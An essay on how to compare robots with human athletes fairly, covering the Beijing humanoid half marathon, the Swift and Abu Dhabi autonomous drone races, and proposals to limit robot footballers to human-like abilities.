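Flash, made by the phone company Honor, was more than three times as fast as the previous year's winner. With the 1.2 factor, a remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in 42:02 to match it. The factor is more an incentive than a measurement, because nobody knows whether a human operator gives every robot exactly a 20% advantage. An organiser quoted by Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government site, said the purpose was to encourage research on autonomous navigation. That is a good reason for the rule, but the organisers should also publish unadjusted times so that readers can see how fast each robot ran. RoboCup's Humanoid League used performance factors in its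 early years and dropped them once every robot played autonomously, as they all did by 2004.

Flash also beat the human world record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before, by almost seven minutes (Yang and Li, 2026, *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*). Zhao Haijie, the men's winner in Beijing that day, took more than an hour. His time is the better comparison because he ran the same route in the same weather.

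Flash's result is interesting because the robot covered the distance faster than Kiplimo by running. A motorcycle could always have done it faster. Only in 2024, Rossi and colleagues gave 9 km/h as the top speed of the fastest motor-driven humanoid they knew of. The result does not show that robots have more endurance than people if a team can change the battery on the way, as it could in 2025. An organiser who wants to test endurance should require one robot and one battery, or at least list every change beside the finishing time. Separate lanes also mean that the robots, unlike human runners, don't have to find a way through a crowd, though mixing the two at 25 km/h would be irresponsible.

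### Swift's laboratory races

Drone racing comes closer to a fair contest because the person isn't in the vehicle. Human pilots steer by radio, wearing a headset that shows the view from a camera on the drone. The organiser can give a pilot and a program identical drones, and then needs rules only for sensing, computing and knowledge of the track.

In 2019, the two best autonomous drones in a major competition still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes later races between three human champions and Swift, an autonomous system built by a University of Zurich team. The first drone to complete three laps of a seven-gate track won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the human pilots had a week to practise.

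Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It won 15 of the 25 races overall, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79%. If Swift and the pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the wins alone don't prove that Swift was better. Swift also recorded the fastest race, by half a second, and its laps were faster and more consistent on average. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

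The researchers acknowledged that the races were unequal in some ways. Swift had a motion sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, and it reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres a second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels about four metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. The pilots' cameras, however, refreshed four times as often. During training, the team had also collected data on the same track with a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone precisely using cameras around the room, but in the races Swift used only on-board sensors.

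### The Abu Dhabi race

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League ran a contest that removed most of the home advantage. They designed the drone and the track, and banned external tracking at every stage. Each drone had a cheap motion sensor and one forward-facing camera. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the single camera as a deliberate match for what human pilots have. Teams had a map of the gates but could not measure the track precisely.

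A team from Delft University of Technology won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team had no outside measurement of the drone's position, so they compared where the gates should have appeared in its camera images with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct the camera's calibration after crashes and repairs. The drone reached 100 km/h. Azhari's team, using the same hardware, reached 43 km/h in the main time trial, where it finished third, so software performance could still differ widely on a fixed drone.

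| | Swift | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the track and drones | The researchers, on a track by an outside pilot | The organisers |
| Cameras | Stereo camera | One ordinary camera |
| External tracking | In training | None |
| Distance | Three laps, seven gates | Two laps, 11 gates |
| Races against people | 25 | 3 |
| Machine's wins | 15 | 3 |

The Delft drone beat three former world champions in a knockout with one race per round. An evenly matched drone would win all three races one time in eight. None of the pilots recorded a finishing time against it. The drone didn't record one in the final either, so the organisers must have decided that race another way, perhaps by distance covered, as the Swift rules provided.

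The times are better evidence. The drone finished its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time anywhere in the knockout was 19.14 seconds. But the network that won the time trial completed only five of its seven flights, and the team had slower networks that crashed less often. Human pilots also knocked out two of the other AI teams, so although one machine could beat champions, most of its rivals could not.

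The Abu Dhabi result is better evidence than Swift's of whether a system works on someone else's track and equipment, but weaker evidence of how often it wins. An organiser could have provided both kinds of evidence by making each round a series of, say, nine races. Batteries and repairs would limit the number of races, but each lasts less than half a minute.

Unlike time trials, head-to-head races also test how a drone responds to its opponents. The Delft drone could not detect other drones. This did no harm against people, but in a race with four AI drones it ran into a slower one and came third. Swift was also unaware of its opponent, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Separate runs are better for measuring pure speed, but to test racing skill, the drones have to share the course and collisions should count in the result.

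### Human limits or the machine's own strengths

Stone and two colleagues proposed in 2010 limiting football robots to human-like speed, strength and precision. They also wanted teammates to differ somewhat in ability, to communicate only through sounds that people can hear, and to have a coach with no more influence than a human coach has. A win under rules like these would support the claim that robots play football better than people, because it would have to come from the skills that people use.

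It is hard to decide where to set each limit. If each were set at the human record, every robot could run as fast as Usain Bolt at his peak, about 45 km/h, and also shoot as hard and pass as accurately as the best person on record. Nobody has ever had all those abilities at once, and a team of 11 such players would be unlike any human side. It would be more sensible to limit each robot to the measured abilities of one actual World Cup player. Rossi and colleagues thought such restrictions sounded rather futuristic while robots still needed handlers to catch them when they fell, but a speed limit seems less remote after the 2026 half-marathon.

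An organiser can instead let machines use their strengths, as Beijing does with batteries and drone races do with reaction time. A win then supports the claim that a machine can do the task better than a person, using whatever its hardware allows. That claim matters for work such as delivering medicine by drone or searching a collapsed building, where there is no reason to slow the machine down to match a person. The organiser still has to state which advantages the machine had, or readers will credit the software with an advantage that came from the motors.

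With drones, an organiser could measure how much each advantage is worth. The same drone could race once unmodified, once with its motion sensor off and once with an extra 180 milliseconds between seeing and steering, which would give Swift the reaction time of an expert pilot. If it still won, its choice of racing line would explain more of its success. A loss or crash would not prove that its planning was poor, because it was trained for a shorter delay. Its developers would need a chance to retrain it before the test. These races would cost little compared with the $1 million prize fund at Abu Dhabi.
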